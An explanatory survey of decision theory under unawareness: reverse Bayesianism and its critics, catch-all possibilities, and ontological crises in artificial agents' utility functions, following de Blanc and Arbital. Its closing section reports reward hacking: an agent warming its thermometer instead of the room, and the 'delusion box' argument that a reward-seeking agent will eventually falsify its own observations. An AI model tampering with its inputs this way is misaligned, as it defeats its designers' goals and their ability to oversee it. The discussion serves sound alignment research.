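Being unaware of an outcome is different from giving it a very low probability. Because probabilities add up to one, anyone who thinks a moth plague has a 1% chance also thinks there is a 99% chance of no plague, whereas the unaware conservationist has neither belief.

An unlikely outcome can also change the decision. Suppose a plague would have a utility of −1,000, and the conservationist takes its 1% probability from the state in which the moth eats the cactus. Releasing the moth then scores 0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × (−2) = −6.1 instead of 4, and she goes back to uprooting by hand. If she is unaware that a plague is possible, releasing the moth still scores 4, however bad a plague would be.

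*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) gives a behavioural test for whether an agent has ruled out an event or is unaware of it. An event is "null" for an agent if changing what her options lead to when it occurs makes no difference to her preferences. If she has ruled out a moth plague, the plague is null but its absence is not, whereas if she is unaware of moth plagues, both are null.

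The contract for buying the moths might have two clauses in small print. One promises a refund if there is a plague of moths, and the other adds a surcharge if there is not. A buyer who is certain that there will be no plague ignores the refund but objects to the surcharge, which she expects to pay. A buyer who has never thought of a plague, and has not read the small print, would accept the same price with or without either clause. This test for unawareness is hard to do, because showing her the clauses would make her aware that a plague is possible. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this is a reasonable ground for doubting that anyone can study unawareness through choices.

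### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually model an agent's knowledge with a set of states. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the moth eats the cactus. In any state, the agent considers some states possible, and she knows an event if it occurs in all of them. K(E) is the event that she knows E, U(E) is the event that she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not".

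In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that a model of this kind can't contain any interesting unawareness. Their argument applies to any definition of unawareness that meets three conditions:

- Plausibility: if the agent is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E.
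- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Under KU introspection, she can still suspect that she is missing *something*, but she cannot know that she is unaware of moth plagues in particular, because that would require her to have thought of them.

The argument also needs a condition on knowledge, called necessitation, which is that the agent always knows the event containing every state. This seems harmless, because that event is true whatever happens. The contradiction then takes four steps:

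1. Suppose that in some state the conservationist is unaware of the moth plague. By AU introspection, she is unaware that she is unaware of it.
2. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of it.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of it. "She does not know that she is unaware of it" is therefore true in every state, so it is the event containing every state.
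4. Putting these together, she does not know the event containing every state. But necessitation requires her to know it.

In symbols, with Ω for the set of all states and ∅ for the empty set,

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

There is therefore no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. Dropping necessitation and assuming only that she knows whatever follows from what she knows doesn't help, because the event containing every state follows from every event, so an agent who fails to know it can't know anything. Under this weaker assumption, a conservationist who had never thought of moth plagues would not know that the prickly pear is a cactus.

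The problem arises because the standard model treats all statements that are true in every state as the same event. "The moth will eat the cactus or it won't" and "there will be a moth plague or there won't" are both true in every state, so in the model anyone who knows one knows the other, although only the second requires having thought of moth plagues.

### Two models that allow it

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoid the problem by attaching knowledge to sentences. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) uses their approach. The model specifies which basic propositions an agent is aware of, and she is aware of a sentence if she is aware of every basic proposition in it. She explicitly knows a sentence only if she is aware of it and it is true in every state she considers possible. The conservationist can then know that "the moth will eat the cactus or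 it won't" without knowing that "there will be a moth plague or there won't". She can also know that the cactus is thriving without knowing that "the cactus is thriving or there is a moth plague", because she has never considered a moth plague. This depends on distinguishing logically equivalent sentences, which a model built only from events cannot do.

The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper keep events but use several sets of states, which differ in what their states can describe. Suppose the only questions that matter are whether the moth eats the cactus and whether it eats native plants. The richest set has four states, one for each combination of answers. Below it are two sets of two states each, one describing only the cactus and the other only the native plants, and below those is a set with a single state that describes neither. Mathematicians call this arrangement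 a lattice. Each state has a counterpart in every set below its own, which we find by erasing the details that the lower set leaves out.

The true state belongs to the richest set, but the conservationist considers possible only the two states that describe just the cactus. Of the nine states in total, "The moth eats native plants" is true in three, false in three, and neither true nor false in the other three, which include both of the states she considers possible. An event and its negation together therefore no longer cover every state.

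The 1998 argument now fails at its third step. The conservationist still never knows that she is unaware of the threat to native plants. But "she does not know that she is unaware of it" is true only in the six states that can describe native plants, so it is no longer the event containing every state. In Schipper's presentation, being unaware of the question means not knowing this six-state event. The argument therefore concludes only that she is unaware, which it already assumed, so there is no contradiction.

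Both models can describe an agent who is unaware of something. To say what she should believe once she discovers it, we need to know how the discovery changes her list of states.

### States built from acts and outcomes

In their 2013 theory of growing awareness, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reverse Savage's definition of acts as functions from states to outcomes. They start with the acts and outcomes the agent is aware of, and define a state as a function that assigns an outcome to each act. With *m* acts and *n* outcomes, there are *nᵐ* states.

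Suppose the conservationist can release the moth or uproot the cactus, and she considers only two outcomes, that the cactus is eradicated or that it survives. Each state specifies the outcome of each act, so there are 2² = 4 states: both acts would work, only releasing the moth would, only uprooting would, or neither would. If she becomes aware of a third outcome, the moth plague, there are 3² = 9 states. If she instead becomes aware of a third act, using the chemical, there are 2³ = 8. If she becomes aware of both, there are 3³ = 27.

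Discovering the plague, a new outcome, adds five states to her four old ones. If she discovers the chemical, which gives her a new act, each old state splits in two, according to whether the chemical would work.

This construction produces the new states automatically, whether or not they make sense. In three of the five new states, uprooting by hand leads to a plague of moths. The agent has to exclude these herself by giving them a probability of zero.

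### Reverse Bayesianism

The standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, deals with information that rules states out. The agent drops the states she now knows to be false and scales up the others in proportion until they add up to one. A discovery can add states instead. Karni and Vierø propose that the agent should then scale the old states *down* in proportion to make room, which is why they call the rule reverse Bayesianism. For any two old events A and B that exclude each other and have positive probability,

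P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B),

where P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is her probability after it.

Suppose the conservationist thinks the moth has a 0.5 chance of eradicating the cactus and that uprooting has a 0.2 chance, and treats the two as independent. She then discovers that releasing the moth could cause a plague, and assigns this a probability of 0.2.

| State | Before | After |
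|---|---|---|
| Both acts would eradicate the cactus | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Only the moth would | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Only uprooting would | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Neither would | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| The moth would cause a plague, and uprooting would eradicate the cactus | – | 0.04 |
| The moth would cause a plague, and uprooting would fail | – | 0.16 |

The three states in which uprooting causes a plague each have a probability of zero. The four old states have each lost a fifth of their probability, so their probabilities are still in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1 : 4. If she later learns that there will be no plague, conditionalising will restore her original probabilities.

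If she discovers the chemical instead, the old states still cover every possibility, so each should keep its total probability. She might split the 0.40 for "only the moth would" into 0.30 for the chemical also working and 0.10 for it failing.

Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how likely she should think the plague is, so she could have given it a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 and still followed the rule. It does constrain how her other beliefs relate to one another. Its defenders see it as the counterpart of an idea behind conditionalisation, that learning should not change the relationships between beliefs it has no bearing on. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a similar condition on preferences, which requires that the discovery not change how the agent ranks her acts conditional on one of the old states being true.

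### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways an agent's awareness can grow. In an *expansion*, she adds a possibility that is inconsistent with all the old ones. In a *refinement*, she splits old possibilities into more detailed ones. Their example is a tenant deciding whether to buy a home. She starts with four possibilities, because the new neighbours may be noisy or quiet and her rent may go up or not. When she realises that her landlord might sell the flat, she expands her awareness by adding two more, one with noisy neighbours and one with quiet ones. When she then realises that interest rates might rise, she refines it by splitting each of the six in two.

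The tenant example also shows why reverse Bayesianism applies only to events that exclude each other. Suppose the tenant gives noisy neighbours a probability of 2/3 and a higher rent 1/2, then gives the newly discovered sale 1/5. The probability of a higher rent falls to 2/5, but the probability of noisy neighbours stays at 2/3 because the sale doesn't affect them. The ratio of the neighbours' probability to the rent's therefore changes from 4 : 3 to 5 : 3 without any mistake in her reasoning.

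Whether a discovery is an expansion or a refinement can depend on what the agent had in mind beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson note that the moth plague could be either. If "the moth eats the cactus" left open what else the moth might eat, the discovery is a refinement because it splits that state. If the conservationist had implicitly assumed that the moth would do no other harm, the discovery is an expansion because it adds a new possibility to the old ones.

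This can change what she should do. Return to her original table, with its even chance that the moth would eat the cactus, and suppose that she gives the plague a utility of −10 and a probability of 1/4. If the discovery is a refinement, the plague takes its probability entirely from the state in which the moth eats the cactus, and releasing the moth scores

¼ × 10 + ¼ × (−10) + ½ × (−2) = −1.

If it is an expansion, reverse Bayesianism takes the probability equally from both old states, and releasing the moth scores

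⅜ × 10 + ¼ × (−10) + ⅜ × (−2) = 0.5.

Uprooting by hand still scores 0, so she should release the moth in the second case but not in the first, although she has obeyed reverse Bayesianism in both.

Karni and Vierø's framework avoids the ambiguity by assuming that outcomes are as specific as possible. "Cactus eradicated" then means "cactus eradicated and no plague", and any new outcome is an expansion. But someone who writes "cactus eradicated" in a table may not mean anything so precise.

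### Discoveries that change the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, and it would be strange to call this change irrational.

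The history of science provides similar cases. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but they had never considered special relativity. When Einstein introduced the theory and they accepted it, their relative confidence in those older hypotheses changed.

Both discoveries are expansions, but Steele and Stefánsson think refinements cause the same problem. Their filmgoer knows that her local cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She knows the owner is simple-minded, so she expects it to be easy. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

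The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a simpler example. You are about to watch someone toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always has a picture of a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side, and you give "Stonehenge" a probability of 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism requires heads and lion to stay equally likely, so each must fall to 0.45. But the coin is still fair, so the sensible probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

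The coin also counts against a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. Under this rule, the agent's old probabilities should stay the same *conditional on* one of her old possibilities being true. The probability of a lion, given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, should therefore still be 0.5, but with the sensible probabilities it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

### Replies on behalf of the rule

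A defender of the rule can say that the old propositions have changed meaning. For example, "the speed of light is the same for every observer" would express one proposition before the discovery of special relativity and another after it, so its probabilities before and after would not be comparable. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and point out that the rule would then give little guidance about ordinary discoveries.

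The reply works better for the coin. Before you knew about Stonehenge, "lion" and "tails" covered the same possibilities. If we carry that event forward under the name "tails", its probability stays equal to that of heads, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and only "lion" covers less than before. But the rule does not specify which of the two descriptions to carry forward.

Another defence divides each example into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, without changing the ratios between its old probabilities, and then changes those ratios in response to evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) develops a rule of this kind, called extended Bayesianism. In its example, a patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor rings to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient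 can't simply conditionalise on this, because he never had a probability for C2.

Under Piermont's rule, the patient first divides the 1/4 for disease C between its two variants and then conditionalises. If he gives each variant 1/8, ruling out C2 leaves a total of 7/8. Dividing by this total gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news ruled out no part of either. A is now four times as likely as C, instead of twice, because the news ruled out part of C. The rule lets him divide the 1/4 however he likes, so his final probability for A could be anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

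The rule becomes much weaker when the news divides every category the agent had previously considered. Learning that the film's language is easy would eliminate some thrillers and some comedies, so it could change the ratio of their probabilities by any amount. Piermont shows that the only remaining constraint in such cases is that anything with a probability of zero must stay at zero. He regards this as appropriate because evidence so unconnected with the agent's old categories can change how she sees all of them.

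Steele and Stefánsson reject the two-step defence because they see nothing that could prompt the filmgoer's second step. The patient gets news from his doctor, but the filmgoer learns nothing new about the film or the cinema. We might say that she is finally using something she already knew about the owner, but then her beliefs obey reverse Bayesianism only at an intermediate stage that she may never go through. Piermont himself says that an agent may take both steps at once, so that nobody could observe the beliefs in between. The defence therefore preserves the rule as part of an explanation of how beliefs change, but the rule no longer determines what the filmgoer should believe after her discovery.

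Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this sort is available, because a discovery does not come with a clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and the ones it leaves alone. They do offer a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between A and B stays the same if two conditions hold:

- The old probabilities of A and B survive conditional on one of the old possibilities being true.
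- The discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between A and B. In an expansion, this means that the new possibilities either exclude both A and B or leave them in the same ratio as before.

The conclusion follows logically from these conditions, and Steele and Stefánsson do not claim that it is a substantive requirement of rationality. It helps identify which discoveries allow an agent to keep her existing probability ratios. The tenant's neighbours are no more likely to be noisy if her landlord sells the flat, so she can leave that ratio unchanged. But if moths that eat native plants tend to eat them *instead of* the cactus, discovering the danger should also make the conservationist less confident that the moth will control the cactus.

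### Suspecting that something is missing

These rules apply only once the agent has made a discovery. To allow for one in advance, the conservationist could add a "none of the above" column, known as a catch-all, to her table. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.1. If she later thinks of the moth plague, she can divide the 0.1 into, say, 0.04 for the plague and 0.06 for anything else she has missed. Every discovery then refines the catch-all instead of expanding her list. Philosophers of science have also used catch-alls to reserve some probability for theories that nobody has formulated yet.

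The column's meaning is not obvious. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the agent can make sense of it if it covers every possibility she has left out. To define "everything else", she would have to subtract the possibilities on her list from a complete set. But she has no access to a complete set, since by assumption it contains things she can't describe, and the idea of such a set may not even be coherent. Steele and Stefánsson credit this way of putting the objection to the philosopher Alan Hájek.

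One reply is that people routinely reason with vague propositions. A commuter deciding whether to cycle or drive may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. Steele and Stefánsson accept that vagueness comes in degrees and is not a problem in itself, but they object to the claim that the catch-all covers everything. The commuter knows roughly what counts as a road incident, but there is no single kind of thing to which all unconsidered possibilities belong.

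Chloé de Canson is more favourable to catch-alls. Steele and Stefánsson cite an unpublished manuscript of hers for the view that a rational agent would always allow that she may lack full awareness, and so would always give a catch-all some positive probability. This is attractive as advice, since few people have good grounds to be certain they have thought of everything. But it doesn't answer Hájek's question about what the agent's probability is a probability *of*.

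Another defence of the catch-all is that it belongs to whoever is modelling the agent, and that the agent herself implicitly gives it a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson think this may suit some purposes, but it describes a wiser onlooker's view of her reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. It also doesn't help her respond to a discovery, because conditionalising can never raise a probability of zero.

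Steele and Stefánsson prefer a "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of possibilities that the agent suspects she has missed and may later be able to spell out. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker may be confident that this would have side effects that nobody can yet describe. Like the commuter, she is reasoning with a vague proposition, but he leaves out details that don't matter to his choice, whereas she leaves out details she doesn't know.

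A subjective catch-all avoids the objection because the agent does not have to define it as the complement of her list. However, it doesn't guarantee that every discovery will be a refinement, which the original catch-all was supposed to do. The policy-maker might discover something she would never have counted as a side effect. And an agent who doesn't suspect that anything is missing has no subjective catch-all to refine.

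### Reasoning about an unnamed possibility

Halpern and Piermont formalise this kind of suspicion. Their agent can know that she is unaware of some proposition without knowing which one. The states she considers possible may contain "shadow propositions", which stand in for whatever she can't describe. If she is unsure whether she has missed anything, some of these states contain shadow propositions and others do not. When she makes a discovery, she replaces a shadow proposition with the real one and discards the states that had no shadow proposition.

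This gives her another reason to violate reverse Bayesianism, because finding out that she had missed something is itself informative. In Halpern and Piermont's example, an agent who believes she is fully aware sees someone else behave oddly and concludes that he is irrational. Suppose a colleague keeps objecting to the moth for no reason the conservationist can see. She assigns probability 0.8 to having thought of everything relevant. If she has, the probability that he is being unreasonable is 0.9. If she has missed something, it is only 0.3. She therefore thinks he is unreasonable with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

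She then becomes aware that moths might eat native plants, without learning whether this one would. She can now rule out the states in which she had missed nothing, so the probability that her colleague is unreasonable falls from 0.78 to 0.3, though no one has given her any further evidence. If she had been certain that she had missed nothing, Halpern and Piermont's model would not constrain her new beliefs, just as conditionalisation does not constrain beliefs after an event with probability zero.

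The agent also needs some basis for the probability that something is missing. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she should look at how novel or complex the situation is, and at how often she has been caught out in similar ones. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, a paper he revised in 2025, studies rules that turn such a record into numbers. His agent repeatedly draws objects of unknown kinds. She can't name a kind before she has seen it, but she can have beliefs about whether the next object will be of a new kind. In the most general of these rules, after *T* draws that have revealed *k* kinds,

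P(the next object is of a new kind) = (α*k* + θ)/(*T* + θ),

P(it is of a known kind seen *n* times) = (*n* − α)/(*T* + θ).

A higher θ means she expects more novelty at the outset, and a higher α means past novelties make her expect more to come.

Suppose the conservationist applies this to three earlier releases of foreign insects, two of which damaged native plants and one of which spread a disease. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under this rule, the next side effect has a 2/4 chance of being damage to plants, a 1/4 chance of being disease and a 1/4 chance of being something new. If the next release has a new side effect, poisoning birds, the chances for the following release are 2/5 for plants, 1/5 for disease, 1/5 for poisoned birds and 1/5 for something new. If α is 0.5 and θ is still 1, the chance of something new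 is 1/2 both before and after the birds are poisoned.

In each case, the discovery leaves the ratio between plants and disease unchanged, at 2 : 1 when α is 0 and 3 : 1 when α is 0.5. Schipper proves that all rules of this form satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because a new kind of object changes only the denominator that the known kinds share. The rules assume, however, that the order in which the kinds appeared is irrelevant, and Schipper also shows that some beliefs that meet this assumption still violate reverse Bayesianism. The assumption is reasonable only if each draw comes from a similar process, and the conservationist's three insects may have little in common with the moth. She can also use the rule only to estimate how likely a new side effect is, not what it would be or how bad.

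An agent's suspicion that she has missed something can show up in her choices even if she can't say what it is. Steele and Stefánsson describe a test, from an earlier paper by Piermont, that uses plans such as "release the moth unless there is a drought". The conservationist could commit today to any such plan she can think of. If she believes her list of possibilities is complete, she gains nothing by waiting, because the right plan already covers everything she might learn. If she would still pay to put off the decision, she must expect to learn something that none of her plans mentions.

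## Utility functions whose terms no longer fit the agent's model

After the conservationist discovers that moths can become pests, her old outcomes still describe things that can happen, though she may have to split "cactus eradicated" in two. But an agent may also come to accept a better account of the world that doesn't contain the things its utility function is about.

An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so its new model may not include them. The utility function still returns a number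 for any description of moving atoms, but the agent no longer has such descriptions to give it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and notes that the agent must resolve it before it can make plans.

Physicists went through the same change and can still tell whether a room is warm, so a sensible answer exists. The crisis is a problem for an agent if its utility function is a working component that accepts only one kind of input. It is not a problem if the utility function is a summary, because an observer can rewrite it.

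### An agent that keeps its old terms

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes a crisis for an agent that makes no attempt to adapt its utility function. The agent's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which it measures by counting the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. It has unlimited computing power, but its designers know no nuclear physics, so it considers only hypotheses on which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms. It can apply this count directly to any of those hypotheses.

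The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest one that fits the results is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do in practice.

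If a utility function gives the same default value to every universe it doesn't recognise, the agent ignores what happens in those universes, however probable it thinks they are. Suppose that the function returns 0 for every universe without fundamental atoms, and that the agent believes in quantum physics and gives such universes a probability of 0.999. Option A would fill a quantum universe with diamond but achieve nothing in a classical one. Option B would achieve nothing in a quantum universe but make a single diamond, worth 1, in a classical one. Option A scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0, and option B scores 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent chooses B. Replacing the 0 for quantum universes with any other constant adds the same amount to both scores, so the choice doesn't change. As Arbital notes, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that the universe is made of classical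 atoms.

The common-sense solution is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and to keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this utility rebinding but gives no formula for it.

One commenter on the article thinks the problem is partly an artefact of the example. In the commenter's view, counting diamonds is so simple that designers are tempted to write a definition directly into the agent's model of the world, which would not work for any realistic goal. An agent that had instead learned what a word refers to could apply the same learning process to its new theory, and would probably adjust its beliefs about the word's meaning along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter still accepts that it is hard to make an agent care about things in the real world.

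An agent may also keep more than one description of the world. Arbital suggests that a realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. A discovery about atoms would not change its description of wings. But according to Arbital, there is no known formal theory of how to reason with probabilities across several levels of description. Arbital also predicts that crises will begin long before the agent discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

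### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposes translating the utilities. He uses a simple kind of ontology called a finite state model, in which the world is always in one of finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A matrix T for each action gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and possible readings are fixed features of the agent's body, so they are the same in the old and new models.

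The utility function accepts only old states, so de Blanc looks for a map φ from *new* states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can send a new state to several old states with different probabilities. The agent then values each new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to:

new utility of state *j* = the sum, over all old states *i*, of φ(*i* given *j*) × old utility of *i*.

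De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so. He reasons that the models should resemble each other because they describe the same reality.

To find such a map, he pairs φ with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) He then asks how well each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. The method makes four comparisons:

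1. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, take an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should match what the new model predicts for the same action.
2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to simulate the old one.
3. Translate a new state with φ and look up the old model's sensor readings. They should match the new model's readings.
4. Translate an old state with ψ and compare the readings in the same way.

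De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If an action really leads to one particular state for certain, the divergence is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the approximation gave to that state. It is zero if *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. The best maps are the ones that minimise the total,

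ΣD(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + ΣD(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and the sums run over the agent's actions. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

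A program that improved random maps step by step found several different solutions that it could not improve further. The best solution from ten runs had the following φ, in which each column gives the old cells that one new cell maps to.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
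| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends of the new corridor map to the two ends of the old one, and the middle cell maps almost equally to the old second and third cells. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible result, though he allows that a more strained reading would have the agent stop one cell short, because the corridor is longer than it expected.

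This goal doesn't test the map very hard, because the only cell whose value is in doubt lies between two cells worth nothing. Suppose instead that the old utilities were 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The new middle cell is then worth

0.503 × 0.2 + 0.496 × 0.6 = 0.398,

or about 0.40, and the five cells are worth 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Nobody could object much to that. But suppose that the agent wanted to get as far from the left end as possible, and valued each cell at its distance from there.

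| Old utilities | New utilities from the map | New utilities the goal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | unclear |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the last row, the right end of the new corridor is four steps from the left end, but the map assigns it a value of 3. No choice of φ could give it a higher value. The probabilities in each column add up to one, so the value of a new state is always a weighted average of old utilities, which can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. An agent that uses this method can never discover that something is better or worse than everything it previously thought possible. If the fifth cell contained a furnace, its value would still be between 0 and 1 on the scale in the second row.

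The method also doesn't flag new states. Every column must add up to one, and there is no row for "none of the above", so every new state gets a value that looks just like the others. De Blanc uses the divergences only to choose the maps, but a designer could also have the agent treat a high divergence as a sign that the old model has no good counterpart for a state. Suppose the agent is in the new middle cell and steps left. It should arrive in the second cell, but if we translate its position into the old model, take the step there and translate back, de Blanc's matrices give that cell a probability of only 0.35 and the left end 0.51. The divergences for both actions, using natural logarithms, add up to about 2.1 for the middle cell and no more than 1.3 for any other new cell.

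He remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The loss can change what the agent wants. Suppose the agent with old utilities 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 adopts the five-cell model, then finds that the corridor had four cells all along. Translating its utilities back with the same pair of maps gives 0, 0.25, 0.54 and 1. The agent now cares less about the difference between the two middle cells, although it has learned nothing about their merits. Keeping a copy of the original utility function would solve this problem, but would not prevent similar drift that could build up over a series of new models.

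### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. It applies only to a limited class of ontologies, and large ones make the computation unmanageable. He lists other cases it doesn't handle, including continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors have been replaced.

In the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter agrees that the problem is important but considers the approach "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. Another likes the idea of making each model simulate the other but sees no argument for using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence of P from Q generally differs from that of Q from P, and the commenter wonders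 whether this asymmetry would make the agent behave erratically as it changed its ontology. De Blanc's total includes both directions of translation, which partly answers this concern. However, a different measure of mismatch might select a different map, and therefore different utilities, and de Blanc gives no reason for preferring his measure.

A map that depends only on structure can also fail when the agent cares about something that makes no difference to its predictions. Suppose a collector's model has one state in which she owns an original painting and another in which she owns a perfect copy. Both states lead to the same sensor readings and respond to her actions in the same way. A map that swaps them scores as well as one that keeps them apart, so she can't use de Blanc's criterion to work out which of her new states contains the original.

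In de Blanc's description of how to use the method in practice, a programmer specifies a family of possible ontologies, writes a utility function for one of them, and has it translated into all the others before turning the agent on. The agent then starts with a utility function that covers every ontology in the family, but the family includes only ontologies the programmer could describe in advance. A physicist in 1900, for example, could not have included quantum mechanics.

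*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translation in terms of features instead of states. It treats an ontology as a function λ that describes any course of events by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear translation from a richer ontology λ̂ to λ is a linear function Ψ such that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every course of events ξ. It recovers the old features exactly, whereas de Blanc's map only has to come as close as possible. Suppose the conservationist's old model records the area covered by cactus, and her new one records the areas covered by two species of cactus separately, along with the damage moths have done to native plants. Ψ adds the two areas together and ignores the damage. If she applies her old utility function to the translated features, every course of events keeps the value it had before. She wants this for the cactus, but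 it also means that moth damage has no effect on how she values events.

### Utility over percepts

An agent's model of the world may change completely while its sensors stay the same. De Blanc therefore considers an agent whose utility function applies only to its percepts, the inputs it receives. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is such an agent. Its inputs include a reward signal, which it acts to maximise. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its utility function still applies, because both theories predict rewards.

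De Blanc rejects this solution because designers usually care about the world, and a signal is only a stand-in for the changes they want. A temperature-controlling agent whose utility depends only on its thermometer reading can do just as well by keeping the thermometer in warm water as by heating the room. Hibbard reports a more general argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If the box exists, using it gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and not using it gives an average of *r*, which is less than 1. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box exists, the expected reward from trying to use it is at least *p*, and the expected reward from leaving it alone is at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). With *r* at 0.8, trying to use the box is better when *p* exceeds 0.83. The agent can raise *p* by exploring,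 so it will eventually use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They apply to agents that seek rewards, and in similar forms to agents that seek goals or accurate predictions, but not consistently to agents that seek knowledge.

Hibbard's remedy, model-based utility, brings back the risk that terms in the utility function will match nothing in the agent's model. A designer can rule out such an ontological crisis only by accepting an agent that cares about its thermometer and not about the room.

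The choice is easier to avoid for an agent that already knows how well off it is. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who revises her beliefs about what causes what, and who values an action both for its immediate payoff and for the information it provides. Utility is one of the variables in her causal model. The paper suggests that it is reasonable to assume she can always observe this variable, though it does not need the assumption. A person who burns her hand knows that it hurts even if she has no theory of heat. The assumption is less plausible for goals that concern distant events, such as the conservationist's, since she may never learn what the moths did.

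### Utility attached to propositions

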